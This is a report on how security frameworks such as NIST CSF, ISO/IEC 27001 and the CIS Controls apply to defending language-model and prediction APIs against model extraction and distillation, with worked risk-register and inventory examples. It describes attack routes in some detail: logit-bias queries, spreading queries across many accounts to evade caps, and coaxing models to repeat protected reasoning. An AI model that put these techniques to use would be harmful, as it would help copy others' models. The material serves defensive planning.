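| ID.AM-01 | "hardware managed by the organization" | Servers that store or run the model |
| ID.AM-02 | "software, services, and systems" | Every model version and endpoint in service |
| ID.AM-03 | "internal and external network data flows" | The paths that prompts, answers and reasoning traces take |
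| ID.AM-04 | "services provided by suppliers" | Cloud platforms, identity checkers and payment firms |
| ID.AM-05 | priority by "classification, criticality, resources, and impact on the mission" | Which models and outputs would do most harm if copied |
| ID.AM-07 | "data and corresponding metadata" | Training data and stored prompts, answers and traces |
| ID.AM-08 | management of assets "throughout their life cycles" | When to retire old models, endpoints and keys |

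For most software, a name, a version and an owner may be enough. An inventory that helps against extraction also has to show what an outsider could get from each model, and by which route. It should include:

- Every model and version still on sale. Older versions may have weaker protection. Zhipu switched to an older Claude model when Fable's safeguards got in its way.
- Every endpoint for each version. Some are cheaper to attack than others, as with the chat and instruct versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.
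- The fields that each endpoint returns and the settings it accepts. Carlini and colleagues' cheapest attack needed both log-probabilities and logit bias, so a record of only one would not have revealed the danger.
- Every API key, with its owner, permissions, spending limit and usual pattern of use, but not the secret code itself. Staff can then notice when a key suddenly behaves differently, which may mean that someone has stolen it.
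- Every authorised reseller, including whether it checks its customers' identities and gives the company a way to tell them apart.
- Every cloud platform that offers the model. The platform may return different information from the company's own API. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, returned fewer probabilities than OpenAI.

Part of such an inventory might look like this for an invented company.

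| Route | Model version | Log-probabilities | Logit bias | Who checks the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own API, chat endpoint | 3.1 | None | No | The company |
| Own API, older endpoint | 2.0 | Top 5, after bias | Yes | The company |
| Cloud platform | 3.1 | Top 20 | No | The platform |
| Reseller | 3.1 | None | No | The reseller |

The older endpoint has the combination of features that made the 2024 attack cheap, and staff who examined only the chat endpoint would miss it. The company also gains little by withholding log-probabilities for version 3.1 on its own API, because anyone can get them by opening an account on the cloud platform.

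The inventory also shows how many queries a cap actually allows. If each of the three routes to version 3.1 allows 10,000 requests per customer per day, an attacker with one account on each route can send 30,000 a day. To enforce a single cap, a company needs to know about all three routes and recognise the same customer on each.

An inventory like this goes out of date whenever an endpoint changes what it returns, as OpenAI's did in 2024. A company could catch such changes by sending a test request to every endpoint each day and comparing the fields in the response with those in the inventory.

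Resellers are easy to leave out because ID.AM-04 covers suppliers, and a reseller is a customer. The nearest match is GV.SC-02 in the Govern function, which concerns the security responsibilities of "suppliers, customers, and partners". Investigators can also check accounts against a list of authorised resellers. An unlisted account that relays requests from hundreds of people may belong to a proxy service, though it could also belong to an ordinary app built on the model.

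### Access for staff and customers

The goal of the identity and access category (PR.AA) is to limit access to "authorized users, services, and hardware". Someone extracting a model through an API is often an authorised customer or looks like one, so the company has to decide how much output each customer should receive as well as whom to let in.

PR.AA-01 covers managing identities and credentials. For an API, this means issuing each key to a known customer, cancelling keys that nobody uses and replacing any that leak.

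PR.AA-02 reads: "Identities are proofed and bound to credentials based on the context of interactions." Proofing means checking that customers are who they claim to be. Because the check depends on context, a company can ask for little proof from someone who sends a few trial requests and much more from someone who wants to send millions.

Authentication (PR.AA-03) is a separate step that happens each time a customer connects. Anyone who sends a valid API key passes this check, including someone who stole it. A company could make stolen keys less useful by accepting each key only from the customer's usual network addresses.

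PR.AA-04 concerns identity assertions, which are messages in which one system confirms a user's identity to another. These matter when customers come through a cloud platform or a reseller. If the platform attaches a verified customer identifier to each request, the model company can recognise a customer it has already banned. Without that identifier, thousands of people may appear to the company as a single account. The last subcategory in this group, PR.AA-06, covers physical access to equipment and has little bearing on extraction.

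Under PR.AA-05, an organisation's access rules should "incorporate the principles of least privilege and separation of duties". Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs for its task. For example, an engineer who maintains the billing system does not need to open the weights file. A customer building a writing app needs text but not log-probabilities, so a standard API key should not give access to them.

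Least privilege could also restore a function that honest developers lost in 2024. For example, a newspaper that sorts articles into five categories needs only the probabilities of five labels. The company could require the newspaper to register those labels in advance. It could then make them hard to change and return only their probabilities. To find ada's hidden size of 1,024, an attacker needed scores for more than 1,024 tokens, and five fixed labels can show at most five independent directions. An attacker could still register different labels on more than 200 accounts and combine the results. Needing that many accounts would stop a casual attacker, but not a proxy network that runs 20,000 at once.

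Separation of duties means no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. A sales manager whose bonus depends on usage shouldn't be the only person who decides whether a reseller's traffic looks suspicious, because a large paying customer can be distilling the model.

Even the strictest permissions have to let customers receive answers, and answers are enough for distillation.

### Data in storage, in transit and in use

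NIST's data security category (PR.DS) covers stored data (PR.DS-01), data travelling over a network (PR.DS-02), data in use (PR.DS-10) and backups (PR.DS-11). For the first three, the organisation should protect the data's "confidentiality, integrity, and availability", which means keeping it secret, unaltered and accessible to those who need it.

Encryption is the usual protection for data in storage and in transit. A company would encrypt its model weights and each customer's connection to the API, but this does nothing to prevent extraction through the API.

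Data in use is harder to protect because a computer must normally decrypt data to work on it. In a language model, this data includes the prompt, the hidden reasoning and the logits for every token. The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI exploited this by getting models to repeat reasoning that was encrypted in storage. To achieve PR.DS-10, a company might therefore tie each trace to its original conversation and check answers for leaked reasoning before sending them.

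A company's decision about what to keep secret determines what counts as a failure of confidentiality. If it classes full reasoning traces as confidential, every trace that a customer obtains is a failure. Final answers are not failures, because the company meant to send them. Someone who trains a rival model on a million final answers may therefore break the terms of use without obtaining anything the company classed as secret. A company that judged itself by PR.DS alone could report no failures during a large distillation campaign.

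### Monitoring queries and linking accounts

Continuous monitoring (DE.CM) means watching assets for what NIST calls "potentially adverse events". The most relevant subcategory, DE.CM-09, covers "Computing hardware and software, runtime environments, and their data". For a model company, this would include the requests that reach the model and the answers it returns. DE.CM-06 covers outside service providers, such as the cloud platforms that host the model. DE.CM-03 covers staff activity, where monitoring might reveal an employee downloading weights.

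Monitoring depends on logs, which NIST lists separately as PR.PS-04. To investigate extraction, a company needs at least the account, key, route and model version behind each request, the settings the customer chose and how much text the model returned. Full prompts and answers would help investigators more, but storing them creates a collection of customers' private documents. It would also attract distillers, who already buy other people's conversations with models.

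Adverse event analysis (DE.AE) turns these observations into findings. DE.AE-03, "Information is correlated from multiple sources", matters most when an attacker has many accounts. In the July 2026 campaign, users sent only a few requests each, so an alarm that goes off at 100 suspicious requests from one account would probably have missed nearly all of them. An analyst who groups accounts by payment card, network address or prompt wording has a much better chance of recognizing that they belong to a single campaign.

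Three other subcategories cover how analysts handle a suspected campaign. They estimate its scope (DE.AE-04), which for extraction means finding out which models it targeted and how many tokens it obtained. They also use outside intelligence (DE.AE-07), such as the signs of fraudulent accounts that companies share through the Frontier Model Forum, and declare an incident when events "meet the defined incident criteria" (DE.AE-08).

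A model company has to write those criteria itself. It might declare an incident when it finds 50 linked accounts, or when it estimates that attackers have obtained a million tokens of protected reasoning. Without such a rule, staff may treat each banned account as a separate minor case and never start the wider response a campaign requires.

### What NIST's draft profile for AI adds

NIST is preparing guidance on how to apply the CSF to AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers all 106 subcategories and adds advice where AI raises new issues. It rates each subcategory from 1 (high priority) to 3 (foundational) separately for three purposes: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for cyber defence) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI).

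The table shows the ratings under Secure, the purpose closest to preventing extraction.

| Subcategory | Priority | Main advice under Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Software and service inventories (ID.AM-02) | 2 | Standard practices apply, but AI inside other products can be hard to find |
| Data flows (ID.AM-03) | 1 | Separate the traffic of staff, ordinary programs, AI tools and outsiders |
| Identity proofing (PR.AA-02) | 3 | Standard practices apply |
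| Access permissions (PR.AA-05) | 1 | AI systems may need their own rules on permissions |
| Data in use (PR.DS-10) | 1 | What an AI system shares with a user is hard to control |
| Runtime monitoring (DE.CM-09) | 1 | Monitoring inputs and outputs can help detect attacks |
| Correlating information (DE.AE-03) | 3 | Standard practices apply |

Identity proofing and the correlation of information have the lowest rating, "foundational", although these outcomes deal most directly with the false identities and account networks behind the distillation campaigns. The ratings make more sense for a company that uses AI than for one that sells it. Megas and colleagues stress that "foundational" does not mean low priority and that organisations may need different ratings. A company that sells access to a valuable model would have good reason to raise both ratings.

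Much of the detailed advice is also aimed at users of AI. On PR.AA-05, Megas and colleagues recommend giving AI agents only the permissions they need for their role, but they don't discuss in that entry how much a customer should be able to extract from a model. Their most useful advice on inventories is to include "AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data" and the permissions of each. This advice and their advice to filter outputs to prevent data leaks both appear under Defend, so they concern the AI tools in a company's own defences. A model company could use both ideas, though it would have to add the fields that each endpoint returns to the inventory.

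The entries on asset management, access, data security and monitoring don't mention model extraction, but many of their further-reading lists include Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, which has an entry on it. The entry on network monitoring also cites advice on rate limits from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

Megas and colleagues come closest to describing an extraction detector in their advice on DE.CM-09, where they suggest that organisations may monitor an AI system's inputs and outputs, for example to find adversarial inputs or anomalous behaviour. An extraction query can be an ordinary question that gets an ordinary answer, so a monitor built to find only those two signs could miss it. Sorting traffic as they recommend under ID.AM-03 would not help much either, because nearly all the traffic in a distillation campaign is external, and they acknowledge that external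 traffic is hard to separate into people and bots.

Under the guidance for PR.DS-10, a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can reach while running. That is a sensible rule for preventing leaks of personal information, but it could mislead a company worried about extraction. It would give a low rating to a model trained entirely on public web pages, however much the training cost and however useful a copy would be to a competitor.

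The guidance is still a draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held a workshop on the draft in January, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues), and three online sessions in April and May. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives its status as "Reviewing Comments" and still links to the December 2025 draft. The project's new name replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

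### More specific controls from NIST and MITRE

Organisations that want specific measures can use NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies generally follow. Megas and colleagues list the controls that correspond to each CSF subcategory, including five for ID.AM-02, 12 for PR.AA-05 and 22 for PR.DS-10. They copied these lists from NIST's general comparison of the CSF with SP 800-53, so the lists show which controls relate to each subcategory but not which ones matter most for AI.

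NIST plans to fill this gap with overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. *A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA* (Huang, 2025) lists five planned overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI development. NIST intended to release the first public draft in early 2026. In December 2025, Megas and colleagues described the overlays as still in development. They said the overlays would help developers as well as users, but they listed only the first four uses, omitting AI development, which is the closest to the work of a company that builds and sells models.

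MITRE had already published its own guide, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), partly because NIST had not yet adapted its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI. The guide connects attack techniques in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue, to SP 800-53 controls. It is mainly for the people who choose a system's controls and those who later check them. It includes interview questions with sample answers because an assessor used to ordinary software may not know which AI-specific weaknesses to look for.

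Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four parts and consider which controls each threat requires in each part. The parts are the environment (the network, computers and storage), the platform (the software that runs on them), the model, and the data used to train and tune it. The same control can require different work in each part. Access control, for example, might mean restricting who can log in to a server in the environment, and which customers can request log-probabilities on the platform. A company that restricted only server logins could pass a general check on access control and still be open to extraction.

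The guide also covers residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place. An organisation can accept this risk, transfer it through insurance or prepare for the consequences. For a company that sells access to a language model, residual risk would include distillation by customers who pass the identity checks, stay within their limits and receive only final answers.

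## ISO/IEC 27001

Companies that follow the CSF judge their own progress, but independent auditors can check a company against ISO/IEC 27001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2022) sets requirements for an information security management system, the policies, staff roles and procedures that an organisation uses to protect its information. Certification is optional, as ISO27001security, a website about these standards, explains.

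### From a risk to a certificate

The organisation first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. It then works through these steps:

1. List the ways in which information could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Name an owner for each risk, and estimate how likely and how serious it is.
2. Decide how to deal with each risk and which controls that takes. The controls can come from any source.
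3. Compare them with Annex A, a list of 93 controls at the back of the standard, to make sure that nothing necessary is missing.
4. Write a Statement of Applicability. This lists the necessary controls, the reason for each and whether it is in place, and justifies leaving out any control in Annex A.
5. Get the risk owners to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The organisation has to audit itself and repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals. It also has to repeat the assessment when something significant changes, which for an AI company could be a new endpoint or a new field in the API's responses.

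Annex A lists 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 for people, 14 physical and 34 technological. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2013 edition called the annex "a comprehensive list", but the current edition calls it "a list of possible information security controls". None of the controls mentions AI models or queries. A company that never put extraction on its list of risks, or that left its API outside the system's scope, can therefore hold a valid certificate. An auditor who knows about extraction may ask why it is missing, but the standard doesn't specifically require anyone to consider it.

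A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on each of the 2022 controls. The controls are likely to stay in force for some time, because a proposal to revise ISO/IEC 27002 had only reached the first stage in June 2026, according to *ISO/IEC PWI 27002* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the guidance unchanged as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022).

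### Classification and access

Under control 5.12, an organisation classifies information by how much protection it needs. A company that sells predictions would classify its model weights, scores and any reasoning traces separately. It also has to decide how to classify large sets of outputs as well as individual ones, because a million fraud scores may be enough to copy a model even though a single score reveals almost nothing about it.

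Controls 5.15 to 5.18 cover access rules, identities, passwords and keys, and access rights. Most of this resembles the CSF, but 5.18 explicitly requires the organisation to review, modify and remove rights as well as grant them. If a customer received access to detailed scores for a three-month trial, the organisation should remove that access when the trial ends.

Control 8.3 restricts access to information in line with those rules. The guidance in 27002 suggests stricter methods for valuable information that an organisation shares with outsiders, such as limiting access to certain devices or dates, recording each use and withdrawing permission at any time. These methods suit an encrypted document that checks the reader's permission each time it opens. They suit an API less well, because cancelling a customer's key doesn't take back the answers the customer has already saved.

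### Suppliers and cloud platforms

Controls 5.19 to 5.22 cover suppliers, and 5.23 covers cloud services. A company whose model runs on someone else's platform can use 5.20 to put its requirements for the platform into the contract, such as checking customers' identities and logging their requests. Under 5.22, it would watch for changes in the service, such as the platform starting to return log-probabilities.

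Like the CSF's subcategory on suppliers, all five controls apply to the organisation as a buyer, so they don't cover resellers or API customers. Control 5.14 is more relevant to those groups because it calls for rules or agreements on transferring information "between the organization and other parties", which can include the terms on which customers receive answers.

### Masking a model's answers

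Data masking (8.11) means hiding part of the data from people who don't need it. The usual example is a bank statement that shows only the last four digits of a card number. The guidance is mostly about personal data but also covers other sensitive data. It advises organisations to show each user "only the minimum required data". Several of its techniques closely resemble the output restrictions in earlier attacks.

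| Masking technique | Equivalent for a model's output | Effect on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | Returning a reasoning trace that only the model can read | Attackers in July 2026 got models to repeat traces as readable text |
| Deleting characters | Returning a label without scores | Logistic regression took 50 to 100 times as many queries to copy |
| Varying numbers | Rounding the scores | Rounding to two decimals left a Knockoff Nets copy with 99% of its accuracy |
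| Substituting values | Returning a summary of the reasoning | A copy solved 71.8% of a set of software problems instead of 80.4% |

ISACA's *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 2* recommends writing masking requirements into the access control policy. For an API, the policy could state which customers may see scores and to how many decimal places. An auditor could then check the API's actual responses against the policy.

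The comparison with masking is limited because masking normally hides a value that is in the record, and a reader who sees only four digits of a card number can't work out the rest. A model's weights are not in any of its answers, but an attacker can calculate them, or train a substitute, from many answers that may each look harmless. The guidance covers a similar problem with anonymous records, which someone may combine with other data to identify a person. A company should therefore judge its masking by everything a customer could collect over months.

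Another difficulty is that a customer who pays for a translation or a computer program needs all of it, so "the minimum required data" is already enough for distillation. The remaining option is to restrict what the customer does with the output. The guidance recommends agreements on how people may use masked data, including a ban on combining it with other information to identify someone. The equivalent for an API is a ban on using its output to train a rival model.

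### Leakage prevention

Data leakage prevention (8.12) is meant to detect and prevent "unauthorized disclosure and extraction of information". "Extraction" here means copying information out of a system, such as an employee pasting customer records into a spreadsheet. The guidance recommends monitoring channels such as email, file transfers and portable drives. Its examples of information to protect include pricing models and product designs, so a company can easily justify adding its own machine-learning models to that list and its API to the monitored channels.

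This reading fits output that contains something the company wants to keep secret. For example, OpenAI's output detectors, which check answers and tool requests for protected reasoning, are a form of leakage prevention. The reading fits ordinary answers poorly, because a paying customer is authorised to receive them.

A company could get round this by controlling how many answers each customer receives. The guidance says the data's owner should be able to approve exports, so the company could, for example, treat more than 100,000 answers a month to one customer as an export that the model's owner must approve. This would at least make someone ask what the customer is doing, unless the customer splits the queries among many accounts.

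The guidance on 8.12 also suggests confusing spies by replacing real information with false information, or by setting up decoy systems. The joint US advisory similarly recommends altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Decoys are less likely than altered answers to harm honest customers, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to access a decoy.

### Logging and monitoring

The guidance on logging (8.15) lists details to record, including user identities, times and network addresses. The events it suggests logging include "transactions executed by users in applications", a description that fits prediction requests. The guidance also recommends correlating logs, much as the CSF does.

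Control 8.16 requires monitoring for "anomalous behaviour", which depends on knowing what is normal. If the company compares each account with its own earlier activity, an account that has been extracting the model since its first day will look normal. Comparing similar customers with each other is more likely to expose it.

Annex A has no control that limits queries. Capacity management (8.6) comes closest, but it is meant to keep systems from running short of resources. An organisation that wants a query cap for security can add it to its Statement of Applicability as a custom control.

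### An example: a bank's fraud-scoring API

Suppose a bank lets 12 online shops use its fraud model. Before taking a payment, a shop sends its details to the bank's API and gets back a probability of fraud to four decimal places. The model is a logistic regression with 200 inputs, so 201 well-chosen queries are enough to copy it closely. Each shop may send up to 50,000 requests a day.

The standard requires the bank to set criteria for accepting risks but leaves the scale to the bank. This one rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies them and accepts results up to 10. Its risk register might contain this entry:

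| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone copies the fraud model through the API and uses the copy to find fraudulent payments that score as safe |
| Information at risk | Weights and thresholds of the fraud model (confidentiality) |
| Owner | Head of payment fraud |
| Likely attackers | A dishonest employee of a shop, or a thief with a shop's API key |
| Likelihood | 3, because the attack needs few queries but also a valid key |
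| Impact | 5, because fraud could continue until the bank replaces the model |
| Level | 15, above the limit of 10 |
| Treatment | Return "approve", "review" or "decline" instead of a probability, and match requests to real payments |
| Expected level after treatment | 10 (likelihood 2, impact 5) |

Replacing the probability with three possible answers would not be enough. In the 2016 experiments, attacking a two-class logistic regression with labels alone took about 50 times as many queries, which here would be roughly 10,000. A shop could send that many in a morning, so the bank also checks how many of a shop's requests lead to payments. An attacker who invents 10,000 transactions leaves 10,000 requests without a payment, which should stand out even at a busy shop.

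The matching lines in the Statement of Applicability might look like this:

| Control | Needed? | Reason | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.12 Classification | Yes | Weights and thresholds are secret, and probabilities are confidential | Yes |
| 5.14 Information transfer | Yes | Contracts forbid shops to train models on the answers | Yes |
| 5.18 Access rights | Yes | The bank reviews each shop's permissions every three months | Yes |
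| 5.23 Cloud services | Yes | The API runs on a rented platform, which must keep request logs | Yes |
| 8.3 Access restriction | Yes | Each key works only from the shop's own network addresses | Yes |
| 8.11 Data masking | Yes | Shops need a decision and not a probability | Ten shops of 12 |
| 8.12 Leakage prevention | Yes | The bank blocks transfers of the weights file and reviews each shop's volume of answers | Yes |
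| 8.15 and 8.16 Logging and monitoring | Yes | The bank records every request and compares the shops | Yes |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | The bank's own staff write all the software in scope | – |
| Bank's own control | Yes | Match requests to payments | Planned for May |

The risk stays above the bank's limit until the remaining two shops switch over and the matching begins. After that, a shop can still save its genuine requests and the bank's answers. At 30,000 requests a day, it would have 900,000 training examples in a month without inventing any transactions. The bank can forbid this but could hardly detect it, so the head of payment fraud has to accept that risk explicitly.

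An auditor can check these lines by sending a test request or reading a contract, without trying to copy the model. Because the standard requires the bank to evaluate how well its security works, the bank could also hire someone to attempt an extraction and record how often the copy's outputs match the original's.

Published statements usually contain much less information. *ISO 27001:2022 Controls*, a public list from the software company Microlise, marks controls with a "Y" and gives short codes for the reasons. If the bank published its statement in that form, the "Y" next to data masking might refer only to card numbers. A shop that wants to know whether the bank has considered extraction should ask about the risk register.

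### The AI standards: 42001 and 27090

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI systems, much as 27001 does for information security. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, say it mainly addresses risks such as bias, unfairness and lack of transparency. They add that neither 42001 nor 27001 has specific controls for AI agents that use outside tools. Their paper isn't about extraction, so it is only indirect evidence that 42001 adds little on that subject. The standard may still help by making someone responsible for a company's AI risks, who can then add extraction to the risk register.

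ISO/IEC 27090 deals with extraction directly. Errico and colleagues described it as a draft in 2025, but ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). It explains how organisations that develop or use AI can detect and reduce security threats specific to AI systems. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including model stealing, with about a page of advice on each. One annex matches attacks to the stages of a system's life cycle and the assets affected.

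ISO27001security's description of model stealing is broader than model extraction because it includes the theft of training data and prompts as well as the model. The AI Exchange, a public OWASP guide that contributed to the drafting of ISO/IEC 27090, treats stealing a model from a live system, stealing it from the developers' own systems, and copying it by using it as separate threats because each needs different controls.

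ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on detecting attacks, because some controls work without detection. For example, a company can limit model extraction by removing probabilities from its API's responses, which withholds them from every attacker, including those it never notices.

Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, a company can earn a 27001 certificate without following it. The company can still take controls from 27090 when deciding how to treat a risk, and a customer could require this by contract. ISO/IEC 27090 is less than two months old, so few existing certificates are likely to reflect it.

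## CIS Controls

The CIS Controls are a voluntary list of security measures from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit. They are more prescriptive than the CSF, which lets a company decide how to achieve each outcome, and ISO/IEC 27001, which lets it choose its own controls. The CIS Controls often include a number or a deadline. For example, a company should disable any account that nobody has used for 45 days, keep its logs for at least 90 days and review them every week.

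CIS groups its 153 measures, called safeguards, under 18 topics, called Controls. Safeguard 5.3, for instance, is the third safeguard in Control 5, account management. CIS (2024) describes version 8.1, published in June 2024, as an iterative update to version 8.0. The update clarified some wording and matched the safeguards to the functions of CSF 2.0.

### The three implementation groups

CIS also sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups, so that a small organisation knows where to start. Each group includes the safeguards of the groups before it. The table follows CIS's *Implementation Groups*.

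| Group | Safeguards added | Total | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | Every organisation, including those with little security expertise |
| 2 | 74 | 130 | Organisations with several departments that face different risks |
| 3 | 23 | 153 | Organisations with security experts and sensitive data to protect |

CIS aims group 1 at "general, non-targeted attacks", such as malware sent to thousands of companies at once. Model extraction is a targeted attack, so a company with a valuable model may need safeguards from the higher groups even if it is small.

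The eight Controls most relevant to extraction contain 73 safeguards, of which 24 are in group 1. None of those 24 comes from Control 16, application security, so a company that implements only group 1 gets no advice on how to design the software it sells.

### Inventories and data

Under safeguard 1.1, a company lists every device and server that can store or process data, including rented cloud servers, and reviews the list twice a year. It also needs a weekly process for dealing with unauthorised devices (1.2). Group 2 adds a tool that searches the network every day (1.3), which could find a forgotten test server that still answers queries.

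The software inventory (2.1) records each program's title, publisher, installation date and purpose and, where appropriate, its version, web address and decommission date. As with the CSF, a company that lists its models here has to add what each endpoint returns. Under 2.2, the company checks every month that its software is still supported, and documents an exception for any unsupported software it keeps. If the company applied this check to its models, someone would have to decide regularly whether to keep selling an old, poorly protected version.

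Control 3 covers data protection. Its most relevant safeguards are:

| Safeguard | Group | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 3.2 | 1 | Sets rules for handling data and lists at least its sensitive data |
| 3.3 | 1 | Limits each user's access to the data they need to know |
| 3.7 | 2 | Classifies data by sensitivity |
| 3.8 | 2 | Documents where data goes, including to service providers |
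| 3.10 and 3.11 | 2 | Encrypts sensitive data in transit and in storage |
| 3.13 | 3 | Uses an automated tool to find sensitive data that it stores, processes or sends |
| 3.14 | 3 | Logs access to sensitive data |

Most of these safeguards protect the weights file and the training data from intruders and dishonest staff. Safeguard 3.3 applies to applications as well as files, so it could also justify withholding confidence scores from customers who need only a label.

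CIS Safeguard 3.13, "Deploy a Data Loss Prevention Solution", requires the tool to identify sensitive data and update the inventory, but not to block anything.

### Accounts and access

CIS wrote its account safeguards mainly for staff. Safeguard 5.1 requires a company to keep an inventory of accounts with each person's name, username, department, and start and stop dates, and to check every three months that all active accounts are authorised. Safeguards 6.1 and 6.2 require a process for granting access when someone joins or changes role and revoking it when they leave. A company could apply the same rules to customers' API keys, but no safeguard requires it to verify a new customer's identity. The CSF covers that check under identity proofing.

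Disabling unused accounts (5.3) helps against stolen keys, because a customer who has stopped using a key is unlikely to notice someone else using it. It does not stop an attacker who opens new accounts and uses them immediately.

Safeguard 6.3 calls for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, on applications that outsiders can reach. It can protect the web page where customers create their API keys, but usually not the API itself, because a customer's program sends requests with nobody there to enter a code.

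In group 3, the company also defines the access rights that each role needs and reviews them at least once a year (6.8). CIS means roles within the organisation, but a company could define roles for customers too.

### Logs, service providers and software design

Group 1 includes a written process for managing logs (8.1), collecting them (8.2) and having enough space to store them (8.3). Group 2 adds details that an investigator would need, with logs of sensitive systems recording the user, the time and the network addresses involved (8.5). CIS also calls for "other useful elements", which for a prediction API could include the details of each query.

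The weekly search for anomalies (8.11) is also in group 2. It is frequent enough to catch a campaign that runs for months, but each of the 2016 attacks on Amazon and BigML took less than 35 minutes. Automatic alerts that combine logs from several systems (13.1) can be faster if someone has written one for extraction. In group 3, the company also collects logs from its service providers (8.12), which matters if customers reach the model through a cloud platform.

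Control 15 covers those providers. The company lists them (15.1), puts security requirements in their contracts (15.4) and monitors them (15.6), for example by reading their release notes. As in the CSF and ISO/IEC 27001, these measures apply to the company as a buyer, so they don't cover its resellers or customers.

Four safeguards in Control 16 are useful to a company that sells predictions:

- **16.2 (group 2):** Give outsiders a way to report weaknesses, such as the one Carlini and colleagues found in OpenAI's and Google's APIs.
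- **16.10 (group 2):** Design software with least privilege, and check the size, type and range of every input. For an image API, such checks can block the finely adjusted inputs used to calculate exact weights, but not ordinary photographs.
- **16.13 (group 3):** Hire testers to attack the application, including as logged-in users. CIS says this is better than automated scanning at finding flaws in what an application allows people to do.
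- **16.14 (group 3):** Before writing the code, work out how someone could misuse each entry point and level of access. This is where a company is most likely to notice the danger of extraction, if anyone involved knows about it.

### A firm of 20 people

Suppose a firm with 20 staff sells an API that recognises 300 kinds of car part from photographs. It has 400 customers, mostly garages, and the busiest sends 2,000 photographs a day. The API returns a probability for each of the 300 parts, and the firm charges $1.50 per 1,000 photographs. A rival could open an account and, for $90, send 60,000 photographs, as in the Knockoff Nets experiments.

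The firm's size puts it in group 1. If it adopts that group, or a customer's contract requires it to, its work will include the following.

| Safeguards | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.2 | Lists its laptops and cloud servers, and shuts down a test server that still runs last year's model |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | Lists its software and adds each version of the model |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | Classes the weights and training photographs as sensitive, and limits access to the four engineers who need them |
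| 5.1 and 5.3 | Checks its accounts every three months and disables unused ones after 45 days |
| 6.2, 6.3 and 6.5 | Closes leavers' accounts at once, and requires a second proof of identity from administrators and from customers who log in to manage their keys |
| 8.1 to 8.3 | Turns on logging and writes down how staff will review the logs |
| 15.1 | Lists its cloud host and payment company |

These measures make the weights file harder to steal, and closing the test server removes one unguarded route to the model. But they don't hinder the rival, who has a valid account, pays the bill and uses the API as intended.

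Group 2 gives the firm a better chance of noticing an attack, because staff review the logs each week and may see that a new customer has sent 30 times as many photographs as the busiest garage does in a day. The firm also checks its inputs and has an outside tester examine its systems once a year (18.2). Group 3 adds threat modelling and testing from a customer's position, which could reveal the weakness before a rival exploits it.

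Adopting all 130 safeguards in the first two groups would be a lot of work for 20 people, and CIS expects organisations in group 3 to employ security experts. The firm could instead complete group 1 and add the few safeguards from groups 2 and 3 that are most relevant to its model, such as 8.11, 16.10 and 16.14.

Even a firm that adopted all 153 would not find the most useful steps against extraction spelled out.

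| Step | Nearest safeguard | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each customer's queries | 13.10 (group 3), filtering traffic to an application | CIS suggests a gateway or firewall, which could count queries, but doesn't mention a limit |
| Return less detailed answers | 16.10 (group 2), secure design | Least privilege could justify it, but the detailed examples concern what users send, not what they receive |
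| Analyse the pattern of queries | 8.11 (group 2), weekly log reviews | The review looks for anomalies in general, and a steady stream of ordinary photographs may not look like one |

The firm has to work out these steps itself. A limit of 3,000 photographs a day would not affect any current customer, and would lengthen the rival's attack from one day to 20. The rival could still finish in a day by using 20 accounts, so the firm should also check who opens an account.

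Cutting the list of parts from 300 to five would do little to prevent copying, because the copies in Knockoff Nets did almost as well with the top five probabilities as with all of them. Returning only the most likely part would help more, but a mechanic would no longer see the second and third guesses, which they may need when the first is wrong.

The firm could also check whether a customer's photographs show car parts. A rival who sends random pictures from a public collection would quickly stand out among garages, but one who has thousands of photographs of car parts would not.

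### CIS guidance on AI

On 20 April 2026, CIS (2026) announced three guides on applying its safeguards to AI, written with Astrix Security and Cequence Security. The guides cover language models, AI agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside tools and data. In *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, Sander (2026) writes for Astrix that each guide goes through all 18 Controls and keeps the implementation groups. He recommends starting with Controls 1 and 2 and listing every model, agent and credential.

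CIS's introduction to its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) highlights risks such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), tampering with the documents a model looks up, tools with too many permissions, and changes made by the model's provider, but not model theft. A longer summary, *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer*, doesn't mention extraction or query limits either. This emphasis suits a company worried about what a model might do with its data more than one worried that customers might copy its model.

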